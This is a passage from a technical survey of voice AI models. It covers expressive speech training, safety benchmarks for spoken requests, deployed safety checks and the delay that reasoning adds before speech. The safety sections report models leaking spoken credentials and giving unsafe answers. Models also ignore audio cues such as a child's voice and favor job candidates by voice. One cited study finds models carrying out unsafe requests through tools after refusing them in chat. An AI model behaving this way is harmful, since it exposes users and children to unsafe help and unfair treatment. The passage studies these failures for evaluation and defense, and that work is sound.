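Adding the hidden states directly, as Qwen2.5-Omni does, more than doubled the word errors and barely improved the delivery. Getting the words right can therefore conflict with getting the delivery right, because a richer signal from the thinker also creates more opportunities for error. Compressing the hidden states removed most of the extra errors and made the emotion easier to detect. A simple classifier identified it correctly 64.5% of the time from the compressed signal, compared with 41.4% from the hidden states.

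Wang and colleagues then added preference training. The model generated several spoken versions of the same written reply and rated them for emotion, rhythm and naturalness, with a limit on word errors. Versions that beat a plain text-to-speech reading were treated as preferred. The word error rate (WER) fell from 4.74% to 4.56%, and overall quality rose from 4.31 to 4.33. When a 30-billion-parameter judge rated the versions instead, WER reached 4.21% and quality 4.38. Preference training on speech tokens should work when, as here, the words stay fixed and the reward concerns sound.

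Preference training accounted for little of the total improvement. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which supplied SASLM's thinker, scored 3.79 for overall quality with its original talker. A new speech generator and expressive recordings, with no signal from the thinker, raised the score to 4.17. The compressed signal added 0.14, and self-rated preference training added 0.02. For a developer whose model sounds flat, better recordings and a better talker look like the place to start.

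EmoAlign and the *EmoOmni* scores can favor different deliveries of the same reply. If a user describes a frightening diagnosis and the assistant writes "That sounds terrifying", a calm, warm voice is probably best. EmoAlign could count that as a mismatch, because the words express fear and the voice doesn't. Gemini's score in *EmoOmni* depends on whether the voice suits the person, so the calm reading could score well. An assistant trained only to match its voice to its words might learn to sound frightened.

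## Whether refusals hold when the model speaks

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in text. In a voice assistant, that training has to carry over twice. The model must still refuse when it hears a request instead of reading it, and the voice must then speak the refusal that the model wrote. For a spoken request, the two steps multiply:

$$P(\text{voice refuses}) = P(\text{text refuses}) \times P(\text{voice refuses} \mid \text{text refuses})$$

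This leaves out the unlikely case where the text complies but the voice refuses. The two most detailed evaluations estimate only the first factor, because their judges read text.

### Harmful requests, typed and spoken

In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of six voice models in English and Chinese. One part of the benchmark covers plainly harmful requests, such as requests for help with violence, fraud or dangerous medical advice. Each request comes as text, as clean synthetic speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages and emotions, sometimes over background noise. DeepSeek-V3, a text model, judged the replies. A reply counts as a refusal if it declines or redirects the user without giving any usable harmful detail.

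| Model (English) | Typed | Clean speech | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o Audio | not tested | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.3% |

Refusals mostly carry over to spoken requests, and Gemini 3 Pro refuses more often when the request is spoken. The largest drop in either language is 4.4 points, for Gemini 3 Flash with varied speech in Chinese. Later preference training can still weaken refusals in these finished models, as DPO on text tokens did to VITA-Audio in WavAlign.

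The results differ for the benchmark's requests to repeat, format, check or save credentials such as card numbers and passwords, where any repetition counts as a leak. Gemini 3 Pro leaked 24% of the credentials when the request was typed and 78% when it was spoken clearly. Counting every repetition is strict, since callers often want an assistant to read a number back. But the standard is the same for text and speech, so the gap shows that Gemini's safeguard depends on whether the request is typed or spoken. The open models leaked most of the credentials in both cases, though slightly fewer in speech.

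Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, seem at first to contradict the high refusal rates. They gave two older models, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal, 100 unsafe requests in each of 14 categories, all in the same synthetic voice. Both models answer in text. Counting only requests that the model had understood, about half of the replies were refusals:

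| Category | Phi-4: refused | Harmless answer | Unsafe answer | Qwen2-Audio: refused | Harmless answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 84.8% | 9.1% | 5.1% | 71.0% | 15.1% | 14.0% |
| Drug abuse | 66.3% | 20.4% | 13.3% | 49.4% | 28.1% | 21.3% |
| Animal abuse | 30.9% | 50.5% | 18.6% | 26.5% | 59.2% | 14.3% |
| Controversial topics | 10.1% | 87.6% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 64.4% | 4.6% |
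| Average of all 14 | 50.0% | 39.6% | 9.9% | 46.2% | 41.9% | 11.4% |

Much of the contradiction comes from how responses are labelled. *VoxSafeBench* counts a harmless redirection as a refusal, while Aloufi and colleagues count harmless answers separately. Adding their refusals and harmless answers together gives about 90% for Phi-4 and 88% for Qwen2-Audio, close to the weaker models in *VoxSafeBench*. The low refusal rate on controversial topics is also not very worrying, because nearly all of those answers were harmless. The results on drug abuse are more worrying, because Qwen2-Audio gave an unsafe answer about one time in five.

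The models also differed in how offensive their unsafe answers were. Phi-4 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers, but their average toxicity score was three times as high (8.4 compared with 2.7). Scores were highest for hate speech, but those scores are based on only about ten unsafe answers per model.

Aloufi and colleagues report that safety was about 31% worse with audio than with text for Qwen2-Audio and 22% worse for Phi-4. These figures are relative, so they can look large when the underlying rates are small. For example, a rise in unsafe answers from 8.7% to 11.4% is a 31% increase. Aloufi and colleagues link the difference between the models to how each feeds audio into its language model, but the two also differ in their language models and training data, so the comparison can't isolate that cause.

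The safety of the models' answers also varied with the speaker's accent. When the same requests were spoken in 48 voices, the safety of Phi-4's answers differed most between African accents and English or American ones, and that of Qwen2-Audio's differed most between Indian accents and American or Australian ones.

### The same question from a child

The second part of *VoxSafeBench* tests questions whose words are harmless and where only the audio gives a reason for caution. For example, a child asks how to drill holes in a wall, someone with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home, and an angry speaker who has just sharpened a kitchen knife asks how to use it. Wang, Liu and colleagues checked that each question was harmless as text and reminded every model that the speaker, the delivery and the background might matter.

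The score is the share of replies that mention the cue and then either warn the user or decline. The last column shows the safest result from strong text models that received the cue in writing (for example, "The speaker is a child").

| What the audio reveals | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Omni, thinking | GPT-4o Audio | Text models, cue in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a child | 39.5% | 18.5% | 0.0% | 92.5% |
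| The speaker is angry | 16.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 88.8% |
| The speaker's speech is slurred | 76.1% | 25.9% | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| A child is in the background | 42.5% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| The background audio is extremist or explicit | 50.9% | 13.8% | 2.8% | 100.0% |
| Other people can hear a private conversation | 94.3% | 50.3% | 8.3% | 100.0% |

GPT-4o Audio gave every child a direct answer. A model can also score low without answering directly, because a cautious reply that never mentions the cue earns no credit. Kimi-Audio answered only 17.5% of the angry speakers directly but scored 1.3%, since most of its replies were generic, off topic or broken.

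Most of the audio is synthetic, which could have made the cues harder to notice. When three adults recorded some of the same scripts, average scores changed by about three points at most. That check included anger and background sounds but not children's voices.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult. The standard version of Qwen3-Omni recognized the child 90% of the time, yet took the child's age into account in only 0.5% of its replies. Gemini 3 Pro recognized 83%. Given the same question as text with a note that the speaker was a child, it responded safely 85% of the time. Its shortfall from the best text result therefore splits into two parts:

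$$\underbrace{92.5 - 39.5}_{53.0} = \underbrace{(85.0 - 39.5)}_{45.5} + \underbrace{(92.5 - 85.0)}_{7.5}$$

Gemini loses 45.5 points when it has to hear the cue rather than read it, and the other 7.5 even when the cue is written down. Roughly 14 of the 45.5 points come from children it mistook for adults, since it would have scored about 71% if it had handled every child it recognized as well as it handled the written cue. Most of the remaining loss comes from cases where Gemini recognized that the speaker was a child but answered as if speaking to an adult.

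Anger is different because a written note raised Gemini's score only from 16.3% to 32.0%. Detecting anger in the voice more accurately would therefore help little. The model would first have to learn that an angry person with a knife needs calming down.

### What a transcript can't teach

These results show a limit of alignment training on transcripts. A child and an adult who ask how to use a power drill produce the same transcript. If a system that receives only this text redirects the question with probability $r$, it gives children the safe reply with probability $r$ and adults the useful one with probability $1-r$. These probabilities add up to 1 however good the training is, whereas a system that can detect the difference in voice could respond correctly to both speakers.

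Audio input alone doesn't solve this, because the training data also has to depend on the voice. A judge that reads "How do I use a power drill?" will probably prefer clear instructions, and preference training then teaches the model to give them to everyone. In the Moshi study, synthetic speech also replaced users' recordings, so a child's question no longer sounded like a child's unless the synthetic voice matched the speaker's age.

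Qwen3.5-Omni is trained to answer spoken questions as it answers typed ones. This should help it refuse plainly harmful requests in speech too, but it has a similar drawback. If a child is speaking and the typed version doesn't mention that, the training teaches the model to answer the child like anyone else. No published test isolates this effect. To avoid it, developers would need training pairs in which the words stay the same but the better reply changes with the speaker.

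Text alignment is still useful here. The text models did very well once the cue was in writing, so a cascade could add a classifier that writes "The speaker is a child" above the transcript. But developers would have to anticipate every cue, and an adult with a high voice may be mistaken for a child and told to ask a parent.

Hearing the speaker can also make a model less fair. Wang, Liu and colleagues asked models to choose between equally qualified candidates. On English questions about competence, Gemini 3 Pro stayed neutral 53% of the time when the spoken words described the difference between the candidates, but only 4% when the difference was only audible. The questions pushed models to choose, and offering a neutral option raised the average rate of neutral answers across seven models from 2.8% to 14.3%, which is still low. A cascade can't favor a candidate by voice if it receives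 identical transcripts for both. A good voice model should use the speaker's voice when a child asks about a drill, but ignore it when an adult applies for a job.

### From a written refusal to a spoken one

There is much less evidence on whether the voice speaks a refusal as written. In a cascade or a thinker-talker model, the words are already fixed, so the main danger is a misreading. If the voice drops the "t" in "I can't help with that," the refusal becomes an offer, although the text would still lack the harmful details. It is more serious if the text itself is harmful, because the voice may read it anyway. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) reports that some text-to-speech models read harmful text as given.

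An end-to-end model chooses its speech tokens itself, so its refusals could also fail at that step. Research on software agents gives some reason for concern. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) describes tests in which models refused unsafe requests in chat but carried out the same requests when they could call a tool. In some cases, they carried out 66% of the requests they had refused. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action.

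Tool calls are only loosely comparable to speech. A model makes a new decision when it calls a tool, but when it speaks after writing a refusal, it mostly has to pronounce what it wrote. The comparison fits best for textless models, which have no written refusal to follow, and least for models whose text runs well ahead of their speech.

A safe reply can also lose content when a model shortens it for listening. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) lists several parts of a protective reply to someone in distress, including acknowledging their feelings, naming the risk and telling them clearly what to do. Since listeners can't skim, a spoken reply may have to drop some of these. This argument is based on how voice works rather than on a measured loss, but it suggests that training for short spoken answers should make an exception for emergencies.

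A developer could measure the second transfer directly by having people listen to recordings of replies whose text refuses, without showing them the text. The share of these replies that listeners also hear as refusals is the missing factor in the equation. They would also notice any speech added after the refusal.

### What deployed products check

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-Live gives the most detailed current account of a deployed product's checks. During a call, OpenAI checks the user's input and the model's output. If the checks find possibly unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help as text or, in riskier cases, end the call. The card doesn't specify whether the checks use a transcript, the audio or both.

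The card also compares GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode on difficult spoken requests that OpenAI generated with synthetic voices. Scores rose from 0.72 to 0.98 for self-harm and from 0.63 to 0.97 for illicit behavior. On a second set, based on real conversations, the score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, but the change was not statistically significant. OpenAI chose the requests in both sets to target weaknesses of its existing models, so the comparison favors the new one.

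For the real conversations, OpenAI transcribed the users' audio before generating the replies, so it is unclear whether the model heard the original voices. OpenAI also doesn't specify in the card whether the judge listened to the replies or read them. Testers tried voices that sounded like children, but OpenAI gives no separate score for them.

OpenAI tested the models with delegation switched on, so in some cases another model may have written the refusal that GPT-Live had to relay. The scores should reflect anything lost when GPT-Live relayed it, at least in the wording.

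One earlier OpenAI product clearly did check sound. ConductAtlas' *GPT-4o System Card*, a summary of OpenAI's 2024 document, describes a classifier that ran while the model spoke and enforced a list of approved voices. A transcript wouldn't show which voice was speaking. ConductAtlas also quotes a passage from the original document that reports anecdotal signs that safety weakened when the input was noisy or something interrupted the model while it was speaking. *VoxSafeBench* found little effect from background noise, but it didn't test interruptions.

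A text filter can stop harmful words before the voice speaks them, but it can't catch speech that never appears in the text. A user of GPT-Realtime-2 described, in a post on OpenAI's developer forum titled *Bug Report*, spoken nonsense that was missing from the logged transcript. It happened two or three times in about two weeks of testing. This is one user's account, and the speech wasn't harmful, but a safety check of the log alone would have missed it.

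An audio check could catch such speech and also take account of a child's voice, but the tools for this are less mature. *OmniGuard* (2025), which presents a safety filter for text, images, video and audio, calls audio filters largely unexplored. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) directly compares models' safety judgments of the same spoken dialogues when they are given the audio, the transcript or both.

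## How much delay thinking before speaking adds

A filter that checks the text plan delays speech by about a phrase. A reasoning trace can delay it much longer, because the model may write hundreds of unspoken tokens before the first word of the answer.

### The parts of the wait

The time from the end of the question to the first sound of the answer has four parts:

$$t = t_{\text{hear}} + \frac{N}{v} + t_{\text{plan}} + t_{\text{sound}}$$

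Here $t_{\text{hear}}$ is the time the model takes to process the end of the question, $N$ is the number of reasoning tokens, and $v$ is the number of reasoning tokens the model writes per second. The model then needs $t_{\text{plan}}$ to write enough of the text plan for the voice to start, and $t_{\text{sound}}$ to produce the first playable audio. Without a reasoning trace, $N$ is zero.

| Design | Hearing the end of the question | Reasoning trace | Text needed before speech | First sound |
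|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | The recognizer finishes its transcript | The language model writes it | Often a full sentence | The text-to-speech system starts |
| Thinker-talker | The encoder processes the last piece of audio | The thinker writes it, and the talker must not receive it | The first few tokens | The talker and decoder produce one frame |
| Interleaved | As above | The backbone writes it | The first block of text, such as ten tokens | The backbone writes the first speech tokens |
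| Parallel (Moshi) | The model takes in audio every 80 milliseconds | The text stream carries it, one token per step | One token | The same step produces the sound |
| Textless | The model takes in the last speech tokens | None in writing | None | The model writes the first speech tokens |

The system also has to detect when the user has finished speaking. If it waits for half a second of silence, every reply comes half a second later, and published timings often leave out this wait. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), for example, users pressed a button when they finished speaking. The cascade then took 1.47 seconds on average, with an 8-billion-parameter language model running locally. It created a complete audio file before playing anything, so a cascade that starts speaking once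 the first sentence is ready could be faster. A rewriting step such as REVERT adds further delay.

Moshi's text stream advances one token per audio frame, so $v$ is only 12.5 tokens a second. At that rate, a 500-token reasoning trace would take 40 seconds.

### Qwen3.5-Omni without a reasoning trace

The most detailed timings are for thinker-talker models. For one user and audio input, the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* lists 72 milliseconds to process the last piece of input, 88 for the thinker's first text token and 57 for the talker's first speech token. The remaining codes for that frame of speech take 14 milliseconds, and turning the codes into sound takes 3, for a total of 234 milliseconds.

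The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives a first-packet latency of 235 milliseconds for Flash, the smaller version, and 435 milliseconds for Plus. The latencies of the individual parts don't add up to the total in the same way, because the talker now handles text and speech in one sequence.

| | Flash | Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker's first text token | 80 ms | 162 ms |
| Talker's first piece of audio | 56 ms | 54 ms |
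| First-packet latency, one user | 235 ms | 435 ms |
| First-packet latency, eight users at once | 352 ms | 955 ms |
| Thinker's speed, one user | 177 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s |
| Calculated time for 500 reasoning tokens, one user | 2.8 s | 8.8 s |
| Calculated time for 500 reasoning tokens, eight users at once | 4.8 s | 16.7 s |

These latencies leave no time for a reasoning trace. In Flash, only 155 milliseconds pass between the thinker's first text token and the first playable audio. At 5.6 milliseconds per token, the thinker could generate at most 28 tokens in that time, even if the talker took no time at all. Both versions are instruct models, which Alibaba doesn't sell as reasoning models. For Qwen3-Omni, the Qwen Team put explicit reasoning in a separate Thinking version.

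The last two rows of the table are therefore calculations, not measurements. They assume the thinker writes 500 reasoning tokens at its normal speed before it starts the answer. With one user, the total wait would be about 3.1 seconds for Flash and 9.2 seconds for Plus. Reasoning would account for more than 90% of both waits, so a faster talker would barely shorten them. To reduce them much, developers would have to get the thinker to reason in fewer tokens, write them faster or start earlier.

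The Qwen Team calls its latencies theoretical, and users of the commercial service wait longer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, listed 0.79 seconds for Flash and 2.64 seconds for Plus on its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in December 2026. The network and other users' requests probably explain some of the extra wait, but the leaderboard doesn't break down the time.

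### More thinking in the same commercial model

Several commercial voice models let developers choose how much the model thinks, so we can compare the same model at different settings. The accuracy scores below are for Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken logic and counting puzzles. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* defines time to first audio as the average time to the first audio token on the same puzzles. The preference rating comes from separate live conversations.

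| Model | Thinking | Time to first audio | Accuracy | Preference rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Minimal | 0.96 s | 71.3% | 1,078 |
| | High | 2.99 s | 96.6% | 1,063 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini | Minimal | 0.85 s | 62.7% | 857 |
| | High | 4.28 s | 74.7% | not reported |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Minimal | 0.97 s | 86.8% | 956 |
| | High | 1.21 s | 95.8% | 954 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | Minimal | 1.12 s | 71.8% | 928 |
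| | High | 1.14 s | 96.6% | 943 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gains 25 points of accuracy with two more seconds of delay. Puzzles like these favor reasoning, but more thinking also helps the model on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model follows instructions over several turns. Google lists scores of 26.8% with minimal thinking and 36.1% with high thinking.

GPT-Realtime-2 seems to gain just as much accuracy with almost no wait, but the first audio may not be the answer. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes optional preambles, short phrases such as "let me check that" that the model speaks before its main response. A preamble would end the measured wait while the model was still reasoning. Faster servers could also explain the short wait, since Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 2.33 seconds for the high setting in June. OpenAI still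 sets reasoning effort to low by default to limit the delay. According to Microsoft's documentation, if a user interrupts the model while it is thinking, it discards its reasoning and starts a new turn.

The model with the longest delay is not the most accurate. StepAudio 3 Realtime starts speaking after 8.83 seconds and scores 99.7%, while Ming-3.0-audio-flash starts after 1.12 seconds and scores 99.8%. Gemini 4 Live, on its high setting, starts after 0.39 seconds and scores 98.3%. The two faster models may reason quickly, reason while the question is still playing, or start speaking before they have the answer. Time to first sound alone can't distinguish these cases.

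### How long a pause users accept

In spoken English, people leave an average gap of about 239 milliseconds between turns, according to research cited in *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026). Few voice assistants are that fast. The cascade tested in *Wait for It*, which used Google's cloud services, took about two seconds.

Maslych and colleagues tested longer pauses by having 54 people talk to nine characters in virtual reality, with delays of 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. Thirty-one people picked a character with the shortest delay as their favorite, and 33 picked one with the longest delay as their least favorite. When nothing filled the pause, people rated the characters as less engaging and less competent at 6.5 seconds than at 1.5. Between 1.5 and 4.0 seconds, only their rating of response speed fell significantly.

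Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above four seconds make the experience significantly worse. That threshold is rough, because they tested no delays between 4.0 and 6.5 seconds or under 1.5 seconds. Their participants were also mostly young and looking at an animated character, so phone callers may be less patient. To stay within four seconds, Flash could write about 670 reasoning tokens before speaking, and Plus about 200, if the theoretical latencies held.

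When the character filled the pause with a thinking gesture and a phrase like "Hmm, let's see", people rated the response as faster at both longer delays, but their other ratings didn't improve significantly. A loading icon with a sound had no significant effect on any rating.

The preference ratings in the previous table come from paid participants who hold the same conversation with two models, whose identities are hidden, and pick one. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), models that respond sooner generally get higher ratings, but they also differ in voice and wording. Comparing two settings of one model removes much of that difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live rates only 15 points lower with high thinking than with its faster setting, which means people would choose the faster setting about 52% of the time. Ratings can be uncertain by as much as 75 points,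 so the difference may not be real.

This suggests that a high thinking setting adds little delay in everyday conversation if the model reasons at length only on hard questions. It doesn't show that people accept a three-second silence, because the delays come from logic puzzles, while the conversations are about things like pizza orders and pool opening hours, which the model may think about much less.

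A slow answer can even help. *Hear You in Silence* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted an algorithm's accurate advice more when it arrived more slowly, and notes that people can take a pause as a sign of careful thought.

### Reasoning in Moshi's text stream

*Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (Shih, Raj and colleagues, 2025) examines both what reasoning adds to a voice model and how to reduce the delay it causes. The researchers trained Moshi to write a reasoning trace between two special markers in its text stream while its audio stream stayed silent. After the second marker, Moshi speaks its answer as usual.

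The researchers started from 1.8 million written questions with reasoning and answers, removed the long ones, and had a language model rewrite the remaining 690,000 or so for speech. A text-to-speech system voiced the questions and answers, but the reasoning stayed text. They also trained Moshi to transcribe the user in its text stream, about half a second behind the speech.

Moshi was tested on standard written benchmarks turned into spoken questions. A speech recognizer transcribed its answers, and a language model marked them right or wrong.

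| Test | Original Moshi | With reasoning | With reasoning and a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 30.2% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 21.5% | 44.0% | 59.8% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 22.8% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 23.8% | 46.3% | 56.9% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 8.7% | 12.2% | 16.1% |
| LLaMA-Questions (short factual questions) | 42.8% | 59.9% | 57.8% |

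On the five reasoning tests, the full method made Moshi 2.4 times as accurate on average. About a third of the gain in percentage points came from adding the transcript, so some of the improvement is due to better speech recognition rather than better reasoning.

Moshi's low starting scores also make the result look better than it is. PIQA offers two options, so guessing would score about 50%, yet the original Moshi scored 23.8%. It probably often failed to choose either option, and training would have taught it to pick one. The ARC-Easy result is more convincing, because 77.7% is far above what guessing among four options would give.

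A better base model can achieve similar gains on some benchmarks without the added delay. Kimi-Audio, trained on far more text, scored 83.0% on ARC-Easy and 71.5% on ARC-Challenge in the same tests without being trained to think before speaking. But it scored only 32.9% on SIQA and 34.4% on PIQA.

Shih and colleagues also trained a version that reasons aloud. When both versions were trained on GSM8K's own questions, it scored 17.2% on the benchmark and the version that reasons in writing scored 17.5%. Training on the answers without any reasoning lowered the score to 3.5%, so the new data alone doesn't explain the improvement.

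Shih and colleagues measured 119 tokens for written reasoning and 369 for spoken, a larger difference than the twofold efficiency gain they describe. At Moshi's speed, these take about 9.5 and 29.5 seconds. Reasoning aloud avoids the silence, but the user waits about 20 seconds longer for the answer.

### Starting before the question ends

Moshi can write text while the user is talking, so it can use that time to reason. Shih and colleagues put the reasoning tokens into the gaps between the words of the transcript and mark each switch with special tokens.

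It is hard to determine when the model should start thinking. In the question "What is the capital of France, is it New York or Paris?", the model has enough information by the word "France". Without the two options, "France" is the last word, and starting any earlier is useless. A rule such as "start five words before the end" doesn't account for this difference.

Shih and colleagues instead measure how complete a question is after each word. A separate language model, Llama-3-8B-Chat, estimates the probability of the correct reasoning and answer given only the first $p$ of the question's $N$ words. Call this estimate $X_p$. Question completeness is then

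$$\zeta(p) = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(X_N \,\Vert\, X_p)}{D_{\text{KL}}(X_N \,\Vert\, X_0)}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the distance between the estimate made from part of the question and the estimate made from the whole question. Completeness is 0 before the first word and 1 after the last. If the distance is 20 before the question starts and 1 after "France", completeness at that point is 0.95.

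In the training examples, reasoning starts at the first word where completeness reaches a chosen threshold. Moshi learns from these examples when to start reasoning, so it doesn't need the second language model during a conversation.

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.65 shortened the wait on every test but made the answers less accurate. The simpler method of starting a fixed number of words early was harder to control, because moving the start earlier in training didn't reliably shorten the wait on PIQA and GSM8K. When both methods had equal waits on ARC-Easy, the completeness method was 4% more accurate.

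A model that starts reasoning too early can give an irrelevant answer. In one example, a user asked what a friend who had just finished college would want to do next, and listed three options. Moshi began reasoning before it heard the option "get a job" and answered that rivers flow through valleys.

The method also needs questions long enough for the model to think while listening. The spoken reasoning questions last 12 to 17 seconds on average, and many end with a list of options. "How many ounces are in a pound?" takes about two seconds to say, and the model can't answer it without hearing the last word.

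Other systems divide the reasoning into smaller pieces. *SHANKS* reasons about each piece of the user's speech while the next one arrives. It can also call software tools during that time, and it completed 56.9% of its tool calls before the user finished talking. The method works with cascades too, so thinking while listening doesn't require an end-to-end model. *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) trains a model to write several short updates as it hears the question, which it can use in later reasoning. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) applies a similar idea to text assistants, which prepare for possible next turns while the conversation is idle.

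### Preference training on the reasoning trace

Supervised training taught Moshi to start reasoning before a question ended, but it often couldn't adjust its reasoning when the rest of the question arrived. Its reasoning traces were also longer than simple questions needed. Shih and colleagues used DPO to address both problems.

The preference pairs come from several responses sampled for the same question, each with an early start. In one set of pairs, only the preferred response ends in a correct spoken answer. In the other, the preferred response is correct and also has a shorter trace.

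As in the study by Wu and colleagues, the loss leaves out Moshi's speech tokens and divides each log-ratio by the response's length. It also leaves out the transcript of the user, because those words don't help distinguish a good response from a bad one. The remaining log-probability is

$$\log \pi^T_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{i \in \text{reasoning}} \log \pi_\theta(y^T_i \mid c_i) + \sum_{j \in \text{answer}} \log \pi_\theta(y^T_j \mid c_j)$$

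Most of the training therefore acts on text that the user never hears. This avoids the mismatch of training speech tokens on judgments about meaning. Correctness depends on the reasoning, and each reasoning token generated after the question ends adds 80 milliseconds of delay. The loss also includes a small SFT term on the preferred response.

Training on correctness improved accuracy on every test and made the wait slightly longer. One reason is that Moshi learned to start later. With a completeness threshold of 0.75, it had been starting about six tokens earlier than its training examples, and DPO reduced the gap to fewer than two. It also answered the question about the college graduate correctly, despite starting at the same early point.

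Training on length shortened the wait much more. The table converts the published token counts to seconds, at 80 milliseconds per token. The second column repeats the scores for the full method without an early start.

| Test | Accuracy, no early start | Accuracy, early start | Accuracy after length DPO | Wait, early start | Wait after length DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 77.7% | 62.8% | 65.4% | 3.9 s | 1.0 s |
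| ARC-Challenge | 59.8% | 43.2% | 46.0% | 4.0 s | 1.1 s |
| SIQA | 56.1% | 45.1% | 45.3% | 4.0 s | 1.0 s |
| PIQA | 56.9% | 40.7% | 46.0% | 3.7 s | 1.5 s |
| GSM8K | 16.1% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 6.1 s | 3.9 s |
| LLaMA-Questions | 57.8% | 56.2% | 56.9% | 2.8 s | 1.7 s |

Shih and colleagues summarize this as a reduction of about 70% without loss of accuracy. That figure fits ARC and SIQA, where the wait fell by about three quarters, but the average reduction across all six tests is closer to 60%, and on GSM8K it is 36%.

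"Without loss of accuracy" is true only in comparison with the model that already started early. The final version is about 11 to 14 points less accurate than the model that waits for the whole question on four of the five reasoning tests. DPO shortened the traces without lowering accuracy further, but it recovered little of the accuracy lost by starting early. Length DPO could also be tried on the model that waits, since much of its reasoning may be unnecessary too. For example, when someone asked which of four things a telescope is best for seeing, Moshi wrote a long paragraph ruling out cells, light rays and molecules before length DPO, and one sentence about the moon afterward.

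Rewarding short reasoning can easily reduce accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes training a text model with 1 billion parameters using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 per token. On GSM8K, the average response shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. By these averages, the reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the reduction in the length penalty outweighed the loss in accuracy. In Shih and colleagues' preference pairs, a short wrong answer can never be the preferred one.

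A better reward can avoid the problem in GRPO-style training as well. *ExpThink* (2026) cites DLER, a method that shortened text models' responses by more than 70% while recovering their accuracy. In speech, *Thinking-while-speaking* (2026) uses a reward to control the length of each block of reasoning, so that an unexpectedly long block doesn't interrupt the speech.

Shortening the reasoning trace helps least on problems where the model needs the intermediate steps. After length DPO, Moshi still pauses for 3.9 seconds before answering a GSM8K problem, and it gets only 14.7% of them right. A stronger model that solves more of these problems may need a longer trace. In tests by Ao and colleagues, a stronger model that finished reasoning before it spoke left users in silence for 12.8 seconds.

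## Whether a model can speak while it is still thinking

A model can start talking before it finishes reasoning. Most models generate speech faster than it plays, so they can keep reasoning while the user listens to what they have already generated.

Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH*, calculate how much time this leaves GLM-4-Voice, an interleaved model that alternates between 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens. The speech tokens play for about two seconds. On an A100 GPU, the model generates about 80 tokens a second, or 160 in that time, and the next piece of text and speech needs only 39 of them. The other 121 can go to silent reasoning. In general, the voice never has to pause if

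$$N_{\text{reason}} + N_{\text{text}} + N_{\text{speech}} \le v\,t_{\text{play}}$$

where $v$ is the number of tokens the model generates per second and $t_{\text{play}}$ is how long each piece of speech plays. The first piece lasts only 1.6 seconds, which lowers the safe limit to about 100 reasoning tokens. Moshi has no such surplus, because its text stream advances at the pace of its own voice.

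The model has spare time to reason only once it starts speaking. "There are sixteen ounces in a pound" has eight to ten text tokens, so the whole sentence fits into GLM-4-Voice's first piece of text. A model that speaks first would commit to "sixteen" before doing any reasoning. Speaking first works better when the reply can open with something that needs no reasoning.

### Chunks of reasoning between chunks of speech

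Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4-Voice on about 400,000 examples of math problems, factual questions and ordinary conversation. One version, STITCH-R, writes 100 reasoning tokens, then 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens, and repeats the cycle. The other, STITCH-S, starts with text and speech and begins reasoning while that speech plays.

In one example, STITCH-S has to work out how many dozen eggs Claire eats in four weeks if she makes a three-egg omelet every morning. It starts by restating the part about the omelet aloud. Meanwhile, it calculates that four weeks have 28 days, which it says next. By the time it has to say the total, it has worked out that Claire eats 84 eggs, or seven dozen.

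The table shows accuracy on spoken math problems. The last column gives the calculated time each version takes to generate its first piece of speech on GSM8K, at 80 tokens a second. It leaves out the time to process the question and decode the sound.

| Method | Average of five math sets | GSM8K | Calculated wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 63.0% | 35.7% | 0.5 s |
| STITCH-S | 78.0% | 56.7% | 0.5 s |
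| STITCH-R | 78.7% | 58.7% | 1.7 s |
| All reasoning first | 79.1% | 64.9% | 5.0 s |

Speaking early lowers the model's score by about a point or less on average, but by six to eight points on GSM8K, the hardest of the five sets. This matters because hard problems also cause the longest silences, which early speech is meant to shorten. These scores are for the model's text. Transcripts of its speech score about six points lower, but the ranking is the same.

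STITCH-S starts speaking sooner than the version that reasons first, and human raters found it more responsive, by 1.69 points on a scale from −3 to 3.

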